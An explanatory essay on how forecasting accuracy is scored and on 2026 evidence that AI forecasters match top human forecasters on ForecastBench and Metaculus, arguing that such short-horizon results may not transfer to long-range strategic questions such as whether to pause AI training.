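# Why accuracy on short-term forecasts may not carry over to unprecedented strategic questions

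## What a forecasting score measures and what a leader wants to know

Judgmental forecasting means weighing evidence to put numerical probabilities on future events, without relying on any single statistical model. Researchers have scored such forecasts since the mid-twentieth century, first for weather and later for politics, economics and war. The forecaster may be a person, a group whose estimates are averaged, or an AI forecaster, which is a language model that usually has search tools and a fixed research procedure. AI forecasters now do about as well as the best human forecasters on questions whose answers become known within weeks or months, which makes them plausible advisers to governments.

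Suppose a head of government must decide now whether the country should stop training its largest AI systems for a year. An AI forecaster with a very low average error on several hundred past questions estimates that, if the country stops, there is a 4% chance that a rival gains a lasting military advantage by 2045. This is a strategic question, with a long horizon, no close precedent and high stakes. Nobody can check the estimate before acting on it. Apart from any reasoning given with the estimate, the leader's only reason to believe it is the forecaster's track record. How much that record supports the estimate depends on what the average error measures.

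### How forecasts earn a score

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers write questions precise enough that nobody can dispute the answer afterwards, and contestants answer with probabilities. A question resolves when an observed outcome settles it, and the organisers then compare the probabilities with that outcome. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from a US competition: would Silvio Berlusconi leave office as Italy's prime minister, for any reason, before 1 January 2012? Contestants could revise their answers until the question closed.

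A single forecast is very hard to grade. If someone gives a candidate a 70% chance and the candidate loses, the cause may be poor judgment or bad luck. Friedman, Baker and colleagues point out in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that only a large body of forecasts can separate the two. This is why forecasting scores are averaged over many forecasts.

The commonest average is the Brier score. Code each outcome *y* as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, take the gap between the outcome and the stated probability *p*, square it, and average over all *N* forecasts:

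B = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A perfect Brier score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a 60% forecast that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would lose office by the end of 2017. If he loses office, the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If he stays, it is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. The original version of the score adds the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2, and scores on yes-or-no questions are twice as large. Some later papers use that scale, but all figures below use the 0-to-1 scale.

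The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The Assad forecast scores ln 0.6 = −0.51 if Assad goes and ln 0.4 = −0.92 if he stays, and 0 is again perfect. The log score penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong forecast of 99% has a Brier score of 0.98, a wrong forecast of 99.9% has 0.998, and the worst possible is 1. The log scores for the same mistakes are −4.6 and −6.9, and a wrong forecast of 100% scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset. In the tournament data that Friedman and colleagues analysed, 19% of the forecasts were 0% or 100%, and they chose the Brier score as their main measure because log scoring would have forced them to alter those entries.

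Both scores are proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a proper score as one on which forecasters can expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes a line. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and states *p*, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

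which is smallest when p = q. The expected log score, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), peaks at the same point. Some reasonable-looking measures fail this test. Score by the plain gap instead of the squared one, and a forecaster who believes 70% can expect an error of 0.42 by saying so and only 0.30 by saying 100%.

The US Weather Bureau meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score for this reason. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier complained that forecasters were studying how to play the verification system when they should have been studying the weather. Under the new score, anyone who gave only probabilities of zero or one without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself". A proper score gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe, but they may sincerely believe something badly wrong.

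### Difficulty, calibration and discrimination

The term q(1 − q) in the formula above does not go away however good the forecaster is. Some of any Brier score comes from the questions. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate that share from the forecaster's own contribution:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Uncertainty depends only on the question set. It equals o(1 − o), where *o* is the base rate, here the share of questions on which the event happened, so it is largest when that share is one half.

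Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, calculates all three terms from Brier scores. The calibration error is how much the score improves when the forecasts are corrected by replacing each stated probability with the frequency of the events that received it (if only 60% of the "80%" events happened, every 80% becomes 60%). The uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast of the base rate. The discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts score than that constant forecast.

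If 5 of 100 possible events happen, a forecaster who says 5% every time scores (5 × 0.95² + 95 × 0.05²) / 100 = 0.0475. That is much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, and the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but can't tell which events are more likely than others. The table compares this forecaster with two invented ones who can.

| What the forecaster says | How many of 100 come true | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill score |
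|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| 40% on ten questions (4 come true), 1.1% on the other ninety (1 comes true) | 5 | 0 | 0.0136 | 0.0475 | 0.0339 | 0.29 |
| 80% on fifty questions (40 come true), 20% on the other fifty (10 come true) | 50 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The forecaster in the bottom row discriminates best but has by far the worst Brier score. The skill score in the last column corrects for this by measuring how much of the gap between a reference forecast and a perfect one the forecaster closes. For the Brier score, it is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the reference score. Gneiting and Raftery warn that raw scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because otherwise they mix the predictability of the events with the skill of the forecaster. A leader therefore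 learns almost nothing from an aide who reports "a Brier score of 0.05" without the questions or a baseline.

The choice of reference forecast also matters, because a constant base rate is often too easy to beat. Siegert shows this with seasonal forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a relative of the Brier score that applies to quantities. The forecasts had a discrimination of 0.079 degrees when measured against the long-run average, but only 0.043 against a simple rule that extrapolates from last summer and so picks up the warming trend. Political questions have simple rules too, such as "the incumbent stays" or "nothing happens before the deadline", and a forecaster should have to beat those before being credited with insight.

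Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Zhu and Ebert, writing on the verification of weather forecasts, note that a statistical correction can always restore calibration afterward but cannot improve discrimination. However, the correction has to be estimated from past outcomes. A weather service has thousands of these, but none exist for a question about 2045, so a leader would have to use a correction estimated from other questions.

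Murphy's split is harder to apply to tournaments because it assumes a run of similar events, such as rain or no rain. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, observe that when questions range across elections, stock indices and disease counts, the choice of which answer counts as the "event" is arbitrary. Rewording "Will the president fall?" as "Will the president survive?" changes the base rate of the set, and therefore the calibration and discrimination figures, even though nobody's forecast has changed. They propose averaging over the possible choices of event. The overall Brier score is unaffected, but statements such as "the model is well calibrated" depend on choices that few readers see.

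### From the expert study to the intelligence tournament

According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), proper scores became a general method for assessing probabilistic forecasts during the 1970s, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology. The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied the approach to world politics. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, economic growth and the risk of war. Most of the questions concerned outcomes one, three or five years ahead.

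Tetlock told an interviewer, in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that his major finding was that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident". Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, reject the common reading that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Experts did struggle to beat intelligent outsiders from other fields, as well as simple extrapolation from base rates on leadership turnover, policy changes and economic indicators. Their accuracy fell for more distant events, at a rate that varied by region, period and topic. The main study had no evidence on accuracy beyond five years, and a few side exercises at 25 years could not be scored until 2022.

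The study also gave its experts little reason to try hard. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) notes that it had no public winners or losers, and that Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part. The next project was a tournament, run from 2011 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community. Five university-based teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on questions IARPA chose. Over the first two years, the questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most.

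Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best method of pooling forecasts beat the plain average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. After the first year, the project put 60 of its top performers, about the best 2%, in five teams of twelve. Mellers and colleagues found no sign that these superforecasters slipped back towards the average in the second year, as would be expected if their first-year results had been luck. The superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin. The project's forecasters as a whole were about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters, who are known for avoiding it.

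Some of the improvement from overconfident pundits to reliable superforecasters surely reflects real progress. In the project's randomised experiments, an hour or less of training improved accuracy, and so did working in teams. But the horizon also shrank from years to months between the two studies, along with the changes in people and incentives. No one tested superforecasters on the original five-year questions, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the gain would remain at the longer horizon.

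### From one set of questions to another

A tournament average is an estimate. Write R(D) for a forecaster's expected Brier score over the kind of questions, D, that the organisers draw from. The observed score estimates R(D), and more independent questions make the estimate tighter. The leader's question comes from some other population, T. What the leader would like to know is R(T), and trivially

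R(T) = R(D) + [R(T) − R(D)].

The track record is evidence about R(D). Ten thousand more tournament questions would give a much more precise estimate of R(D) but would not narrow the bracket. To fill in the bracket, the leader needs a further premise, that the two sets of questions are alike in whatever the forecaster's accuracy depends on. Skill transfers when it is shown on one set and also holds on the other.

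How strong the premise has to be depends on how a leader uses the forecasts. A leader choosing between two advisers needs only their ranking to carry over. A leader who wants to take a 4% forecast at face value and weigh it against the harm of a year's delay needs calibration to carry over, meaning that about one in twenty-five of the strategic events to which the forecaster gives a 4% chance would have to happen. The ranking could easily carry over even if the calibration did not.

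Some transfer of forecasting skill is well established. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics, so their accuracy was not just luck or knowledge of one region. But all the questions came from the same sponsor, had to resolve while the study was running, and hardly varied in form.

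An average score also doesn't show how much accuracy varies from question to question. Friedman and colleagues put the superforecasters' mean Brier score over the tournament's four years at 0.093 across 380 questions, and their median at 0.032. The superforecasters were very close to the truth on half the questions, but a minority of bad misses pulled the mean up to nearly three times the median. A leader with a single question can't tell from the average whether the forecast would be one of those misses.

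Strategic questions differ from tournament questions in at least six ways that could widen the bracket. The most obvious is the time horizon. The average forecast in the four-year data came 76 days before its question closed, and Friedman and colleagues state that the data cannot be used to assess forecasts made several years ahead. On questions open for at least a month, superforecasters had an average error of about 0.035 in the last week and 0.125 in the first, while untrained people working alone had about 0.13 in the last week and 0.23 in the first. Superforecasters were about as accurate at the start as the others were at the end, but their own error was still more than three times as high in the first week as in the last. These figures don't show how accurate anyone would be over twenty years.

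The questions also differ in whether they have precedents. The project's training taught people to look for a reference class, the set of past cases from which to take a base rate, and then to adjust. There are plenty of past cases for estimating how often prime ministers in a given position fall within three months, but none of a country halting its largest AI training runs in the middle of a technological race. A forecaster would have to choose a stand-in, such as arms control treaties, export bans or wartime research pauses, and that choice may decide the answer before any forecasting skill comes into play.

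Catastrophes are also rare, and the Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasts at very low probabilities. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, and one forecaster says 0.1% while another says 1%. Their tenfold disagreement could justify very different budgets, but their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.009², or about 0.00008, which is negligible in an average near 0.09. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend log scores for such questions because they are more sensitive at low probabilities.

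The four-year data contain 888,328 forecasts, but Friedman and colleagues used the 380 questions as their unit of analysis because forecasts on the same question are likely to be right or wrong together. Strategic questions about AI may be linked in the same way. If twenty of them depend on how fast the technology improves, a forecaster who is wrong about that can be wrong on all twenty, so having many estimates offers less protection against error than it seems to.

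A leader also wants to know what an action would cause, whereas tournament contestants mostly forecast events they don't influence. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some condition comes about, but a causal forecast estimates the difference that bringing about the condition would make. Karger and colleagues give the example of a carbon tax that would work but that politicians adopt only once Florida is under water. Forecasters who expect this will rightly predict terrible climate damage if the tax is adopted, and a careless reader will conclude that the tax does harm.

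Finally, it may never be possible to score the forecast. Karger and colleagues, who include the founder of this line of research, write that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned" with the aim of producing usable forecasts of existential risk. They still expect such tournaments to be worth running, because even forecasters who see only a few years ahead could help adjust policy in time. But the questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, and claims about what would have happened under a different policy can never be checked. If the leader halts training, nobody will observe the same year with training under way, so half of the comparison that the 4% was meant to inform can never be scored.

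## AI forecasters on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus tournaments

A company that wants to sell an AI forecaster to a government can cite two main bodies of evidence. ForecastBench is a public benchmark run continuously by the Forecasting Research Institute. Metaculus is an online forecasting platform that holds seasonal contests, some for AI systems and some mainly for people. Both use questions about events that have not happened yet, so no contestant can have read the answers, and both compare AI systems with people who have excellent forecasting records. In 2026, the AI systems roughly caught up with these people in both.

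### How ForecastBench sets and scores its questions

Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, who have both written about the limits of tournaments for existential risk, helped design ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates from public data on armed conflict, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia pages. The other half are market questions, taken from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and a forecasting site run by the RAND Corporation. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's estimate of its probability.

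Most of the scoring so far covers short horizons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a new system gets a provisional rank once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, typically about ten days after it submits forecasts. It enters the main table after 50 days. The benchmark also includes longer-range questions, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, written after a February 2026 survey, notes that these were still pending.

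ForecastBench's human forecasts all date from 21 July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. The benchmark uses their median forecast. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 dataset questions had resolved. The AI systems have mostly answered other, later questions, so comparing raw Brier scores would confuse skill with the luck of getting easier questions, as Gneiting and Raftery warned.

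ForecastBench therefore subtracts a measure of difficulty from each question's squared error. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published code and data, explains how this works for market questions in the main table. The difficulty of a question is the squared error of the market's own price on the day forecasts were due. Averaged over questions,

adjusted score = average of (forecaster's squared error − market's squared error).

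A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market. On their 57 questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them.

A last step turns the adjusted score into a percentage called the Brier Index, which Epoch AI, another research group, describes as running from 0% (always maximally wrong) through 50% (an uninformed guess) to 100% (perfect):

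index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)),

where C is the average difficulty of all the market questions so far. In August 2026 C was 0.0769, which gives the superforecasters 75.6 on market questions. The overall score is the plain average of the market and dataset halves, so each of their 57 market questions carries about nine times the weight of one of their dataset questions.

The adjustment seems to work fairly well. In the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by raw Brier score. But the published index is a poor guide to change over time. Dominus found that the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. C had risen by 37% because the newer questions were harder. Comparing an AI system's August index with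 the superforecasters' April index would therefore have exaggerated the humans' lead.

### Parity in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it for relevance. It then collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning before it produces a final forecast.

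The institute tested each system against the assumption that it was as accurate as the superforecasters. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance in which questions came up would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The p-values for xAI's two submissions were 0.15 and 0.16, and Google DeepMind's was 0.14. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 before calling a difference real.

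Such a test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because there is too little data to show it. Human data on market questions are limited. Dominus calculates that the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' edge over the market runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354 Brier points, so the true edge could be negligible or about twice the measured one. An AI system could therefore be somewhat better or worse than the superforecasters without the test detecting a difference.

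AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 submissions ranked above them by July on the provisional table, which covers only dataset questions. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions, the first AI system from a named team to do so. The institute considers this significant because market questions often call for judgment about novel, one-off events, while forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up a lot of data and working out base rates.

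### The age of the human baseline

Eight days later Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, published a reply titled *Not So Fast*. The reply objects that steadily improving machines were compared with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. It adds that the 39 superforecasters had worked largely alone and had hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. *Not So Fast* also argues that many market questions, such as the one about Messi and Ronaldo, are really dataset questions and have little in common with what decision-makers ask the company.

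Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest, but the institute concedes part of the first point. In its announcement, it lists the 2024 baseline as a caveat, says that the statistical comparison becomes less reliable with time, and promises a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026. The difficulty adjustment accounts for questions becoming harder or easier, but not for market prices becoming more accurate. If they have, an edge over 2024 prices would be less impressive today. The adjustment also doesn't account for people now having better tools, which could well make a new human baseline stronger. Metaculus (2026), in a synthesis of its own analyses and other research, cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, made human forecasters 24–28% more accurate.

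Taking the median of 39 forecasts gives the benefit of pooling, which weakens the objection that the superforecasters worked alone. But they did not discuss their forecasts, and the Good Judgment Project's experiments found that teamwork improved accuracy, so the AI systems have matched superforecasters working below their best.

Good Judgment reports another concern, raised by a superforecaster in the institute's February 2026 survey. New AI systems take the test every two weeks, and the respondent argued that after so many attempts, one was bound to pass the superforecasters' score by luck. Luck would be a good explanation if only one system had narrowly passed that score, but it is a weaker one when systems from several unrelated developers have reached about the same level within a few months.

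### The market price in the prompt

The most serious objection is that each market question comes with the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. The institute had itself reported a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices the model was shown, and Good Judgment asks whether the top systems are forecasting or passing on the market's opinion "with extra steps".

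In August 2026, Dominus used 423,396 resolved forecasts to test how many of ForecastBench's entrants beat the market. Of the 527 with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. With 527 tests, a few entrants will look better than the market by luck, so Dominus applied a standard correction for multiple testing. After the correction, none reliably beat the market. Cassi's system (an adjusted score of −0.0220) and the superforecasters (−0.0173) came closest, and each would have significantly beaten the market if it were the only one tested.

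The adjusted score compares entrants with the price on the due date, not the older price they "were handed", as Dominus describes it. The later price reflects ten more days of news and has a Brier score of 0.077 instead of 0.084, so it is slightly harder to beat. The best entrants would look a little better against the older price. On the published index, a contestant who copied the older price would get 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Of the 273 entries in the main table, 204 scored no higher than 70.9.

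The AI systems' failure to reliably beat the market price reflects the markets as much as the systems. Half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for anyone to improve on it. The superforecasters also had the price, and some cited it in their written explanations, but they did not reliably beat it either. A standard that disqualifies the AI systems for this would also disqualify the superforecasters.

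Strategic questions, such as what happens by 2045 if a country halts its AI training, have no deep market, so a leader needs to know how well AI systems forecast without a market price. ForecastBench tests its own baseline models on identical questions with and without the price. Their median score on market questions was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 earned by always answering 50%. A system can therefore score well on market questions when it sees the price, yet have almost no skill of its own. These baseline models are much weaker than Cassi's system, and according to Metaculus they work without access to news, so their scores should not be taken as a measure of the best AI forecasters.

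In a July 2026 *Financial Times* test, summarised by Good Judgment, an AI system forecast past US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions as well as the market did, with controls to keep later information out. According to its explanations, it relied heavily on trackers of market prices. Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when superforecasters put a rate cut at 100% while the market put it in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but this is slim evidence that they forecast better than the market. A 92% forecast has a Brier score of only 0.0064 when the event happens, and a forecaster who always rounded 92% up to 100% would score as well as the superforecasters until one of the predicted events failed to happen.

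In the same reply, Good Judgment pointed out that human professionals had beaten AI systems by a large margin in all of Metaculus's quarterly contests. That was true of the results published by then, but the next two seasons were much closer.

### Six seasons of bots against professionals

Metaculus runs a series of contests called FutureEval for AI forecasters, which it calls bots. Developers enter their bots to compete for a share of the prize money, which Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) puts at $175,000 a year. Metaculus also hires ten Pro Forecasters as a human benchmark, and selects them for their records on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

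*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports on the contest held from January to April 2026. The 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, all due to resolve by the end of May. The Pros answered 99 of these, picked at random. Typical subjects were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. The Pros had three days for each question and could talk to each other, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

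Metaculus ranked the bots on the 198 questions that the Pros did not answer, and made a team of the best ten. This keeps the comparison fair, since no bot got into the team by being lucky on the questions that counted. The team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts, and so was the Pros'. The head-to-head score for each question is a difference in log scores:

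100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened ÷ Pro team's probability for what happened).

If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the Pros give it 75% and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln 0.8, or about −22. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The last column of the table converts the average score into a typical ratio, which shows how much less probability the bots gave to what happened than the Pros did.

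| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Probability given to what happened, compared with the Pros |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.2% lower |
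| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.3% lower |

The result in the fifth row would have been hard to predict from the first four. The bots had shown no clear improvement for a year, and in spring 2025 they suffered their heaviest defeat, over 93 questions. Less than a year later they were almost level. Newer models and better use of them both contributed. Until mid-2025 a bot with a single prompt could finish near the top, but in spring 2026 the best such bot came 18th, behind systems that organised their research and reasoning in several steps.

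*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest result, a lead of 0.26 points for the Pros with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur in about 93.5% of such contests. This is not the probability that the teams are equal. The rough interval in the last row, calculated from the p-value, allows either team a true lead of up to about six points. The summer average is closer to zero than the spring average, but its interval is wider, so the true difference is less certain. Even a six-point lead would be modest, roughly the difference in score between forecasting 50% and 47% for an event that then happens.

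The individual rankings favour the humans more than the team scores do. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, Wilson reports, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. The bots' parity with the Pros also depends on which bots are on the team. A team of all 274 bots entered in summer scored −12.08 against the Pros, about the same as the best ten had scored in 2024. The evidence that AI forecasts as well as professionals therefore covers only a small group of systems that had already done well on other questions, and a leader who hears that claim should ask which systems it refers to.

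### The Metaculus Cup

The Cup is Metaculus's most popular contest for people, and bots may enter but not win prizes. It is also a less demanding comparison. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander says the Cup has about fifty questions a season, such as who would win the elections in Nepal, and that every forecasting competition involves a lot of luck. Metaculus (2026) says the current Cup has new topical questions every week over a season of about four months.

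AI entrants climbed the rankings quickly here too. Metaculus's own bots, which run on a simple prompt, finished 37th of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 that autumn and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. These ranks overstate their skill, because many entrants answer only a few questions. Among the 54 people who answered more than three quarters of the spring questions, the bot also came 33rd, in the lower half. Specialised systems did much better, and one from the company Preseen came third that spring.

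When the next Cup ended in September 2026, AI systems held the top two places, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won the Cup before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). AI systems had also held five of the top ten places on 20 August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) by Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, but he still compares these placings to exhibition results, which cannot prove that AI systems are as good as the best human forecasters.

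Winning a contest of about fifty questions seems to take both skill and luck, and the more strong entrants there are, the more luck the winner probably had. The comparison with Pro forecasters deserves more weight than the Metaculus Cup because it involves fewer contestants and a fixed test.

### Leakage in tests on past questions

Claims that AI had overtaken the best human forecasters began well before 2026. They rested mostly on tests in which researchers gave a model questions that had already resolved and asked it to forecast as if it did not know the outcome. This method avoids the wait for events, but it is prone to leakage, where later knowledge gets into the forecast. The model may have learned the outcome from its training data, or its search tool may return an article published after the date on which it is supposed to be forecasting. A search engine's date filter can let such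 an article through if it misdates the page.

Metaculus reviewed the leading claims of this kind in May 2026 and found none of them conclusive. In one study, a system scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). The study had statistically recalibrated the system's forecasts but not the crowd's. Without recalibration, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. When another researcher informally tested the system on different questions, the result did not replicate.

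A more careful study tested a system called the AIA Forecaster on two past rounds of ForecastBench. It scored 0.108, slightly better than the superforecaster median of 0.111. Its developers reported leakage in 1.65% of search results. Even that small share could matter, because an article that gives away the answer can be more useful than all the other search results together, and the system led by only 0.003. The developers also ran a live test on 64 market questions, which they considered too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from that of the market consensus.

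Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. Metaculus cites an experiment that asked models to pretend not to know past outcomes and measured a 52% gap in Brier score. Live contests avoid this problem, so the 2026 results deserve more trust than the earlier claims.

Leakage is a particular obstacle to measuring long-range forecasting skill. Short-term skill can be measured live within a season, but a live test of twenty-year forecasts takes twenty years. Testing a current model's twenty-year forecasts this year would require questions from 2006, and its training data covers most of what has happened since.

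### How accuracy varies with the kind of question

The order of events in 2026 suggests that data-rich questions on ForecastBench were easier for AI systems than questions about one-off events. Some superforecasters in the February survey expected this difference to persist. They thought AI excelled at weather, sports and finance but struggled with geopolitical judgment where data are sparse.

In Metaculus's spring contest, the bot team scored +3.47 against the Pros on numeric questions, −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice questions. The last figure comes from only nine questions, and Metaculus warns against putting much weight on any of the three. If the pattern is real, the bots' lead on questions such as the average price of petrol in April partly made up for a deficit on questions about whether something would happen. Most of the questions that worry heads of government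 are about whether something will happen.

Dominus sorted ForecastBench's market questions by how certain the market was, and found that the average entrant did best, relative to the price, where the price was close to 50%. This may reflect the market's weakness on uncertain questions more than the entrants' insight, because a contestant who says 50% to everything also ties with the market on those questions, and loses heavily to it when the price is 97% and right. The result therefore may not show that AI systems contribute most where the crowd knows least, which would be encouraging for strategic questions.

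How the successful bots work is more informative than these breakdowns, because it shows what their accuracy depends on. Metaculus surveyed developers after its autumn 2025 contest:

- 40% of the top 15 prize-winners had their bots calculate base rates explicitly, against 7% in the bottom half of the winners.
- 34% of the prize-winners had them look up similar questions that had already resolved. None of the non-winners did.
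- 38% of the prize-winners capped their forecasts at a maximum and minimum, and among the winners this had the strongest link with the score.

The first two techniques require past cases. A bot can use many quarters of past data to forecast Tesla's deliveries, but to forecast a halt to AI training it would have to choose analogous events instead, and the tournament results don't measure how well it does that.

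Capping probabilities makes sense in a tournament, where one wrong answer given with near-certainty can erase a season's gains. It would do harm on catastrophic risks, because a bot with a floor of 1% gives the same forecast for a disaster with a 1 in 100 chance as for one with a 1 in 100,000 chance. Its forecasts can't show how unlikely such a disaster is, which is the information needed to answer the strategic question.

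The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots encourages another such habit. It includes the reminder that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", because the world usually changes slowly. The advice was sound for the spring contest, where 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved as "no", much as on Metaculus generally. The status quo usually survives a few months, but much of it probably won't survive twenty years of rapid technological change, and a forecaster who gave it the same extra weight would be wrong in the same direction on one question after another.

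AI systems could still do well on unprecedented questions. De Neufville has come to think that hard-to-quantify judgment matters less than forecasters like to believe, and that people often fall back on it because a proper analysis would take too long. Preseen's system read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government documents for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. An AI system could study the history of arms control just as thoroughly. But someone still has to show that this helps when the precedents are remote, and the first evidence on other kinds of question is mixed. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

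### What the scores establish

| | ForecastBench | Metaculus bot tournament, spring 2026 | Metaculus Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of scored questions | Main ranking from 50 days after submission; many longer questions still pending | Resolved between January and May 2026 | Within a season of about four months |
| Number of questions | 500 in each round; superforecasters' score rests on 57 market and 521 dataset questions | 297 for bots, 99 of them shared with Pros | About 50 a season |
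| Type of question | Yes-or-no; half from data series, half from markets | On the 99 shared questions: 63 yes-or-no, 27 numeric, 9 multiple-choice | Topical, on politics and world events among other subjects |
| Human comparison | Median of 39 superforecasters, July 2024 | Median or average forecast of ten Pros working on the same questions | Everyone who enters |
| Market price supplied | Yes, on market questions | No | No |
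| Best AI result | Indistinguishable from superforecasters | Pros ahead by 1.25 points, within chance (0.26 in summer) | First and second place, September 2026 |

The contests have different weaknesses, so it is hard to explain away all three results. ForecastBench supplies market prices and has an old human baseline, but Metaculus's Pros answered the same questions as the bots in 2026. The Pros could confer, and the bots' prompts included no market price. The Cup is small enough that chance could have affected who came first, but the Pro comparison doesn't depend on that. Leakage doesn't affect either organisation's live results. The most likely explanation is that the best AI systems are about as good as the best human forecasters on public questions that resolve within a few months.

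Metaculus's spring contest included questions on geopolitics, elections, economics, health, law, space and nuclear risks. A leader governing through a technological race would ask hundreds of similar questions, such as whether a rival's laboratory will release a model by June, whether a bill will get through committee, or how many advanced chips a factory will ship this quarter. The evidence supports taking a top AI system's forecasts on such questions about as seriously as those of a panel of professionals.

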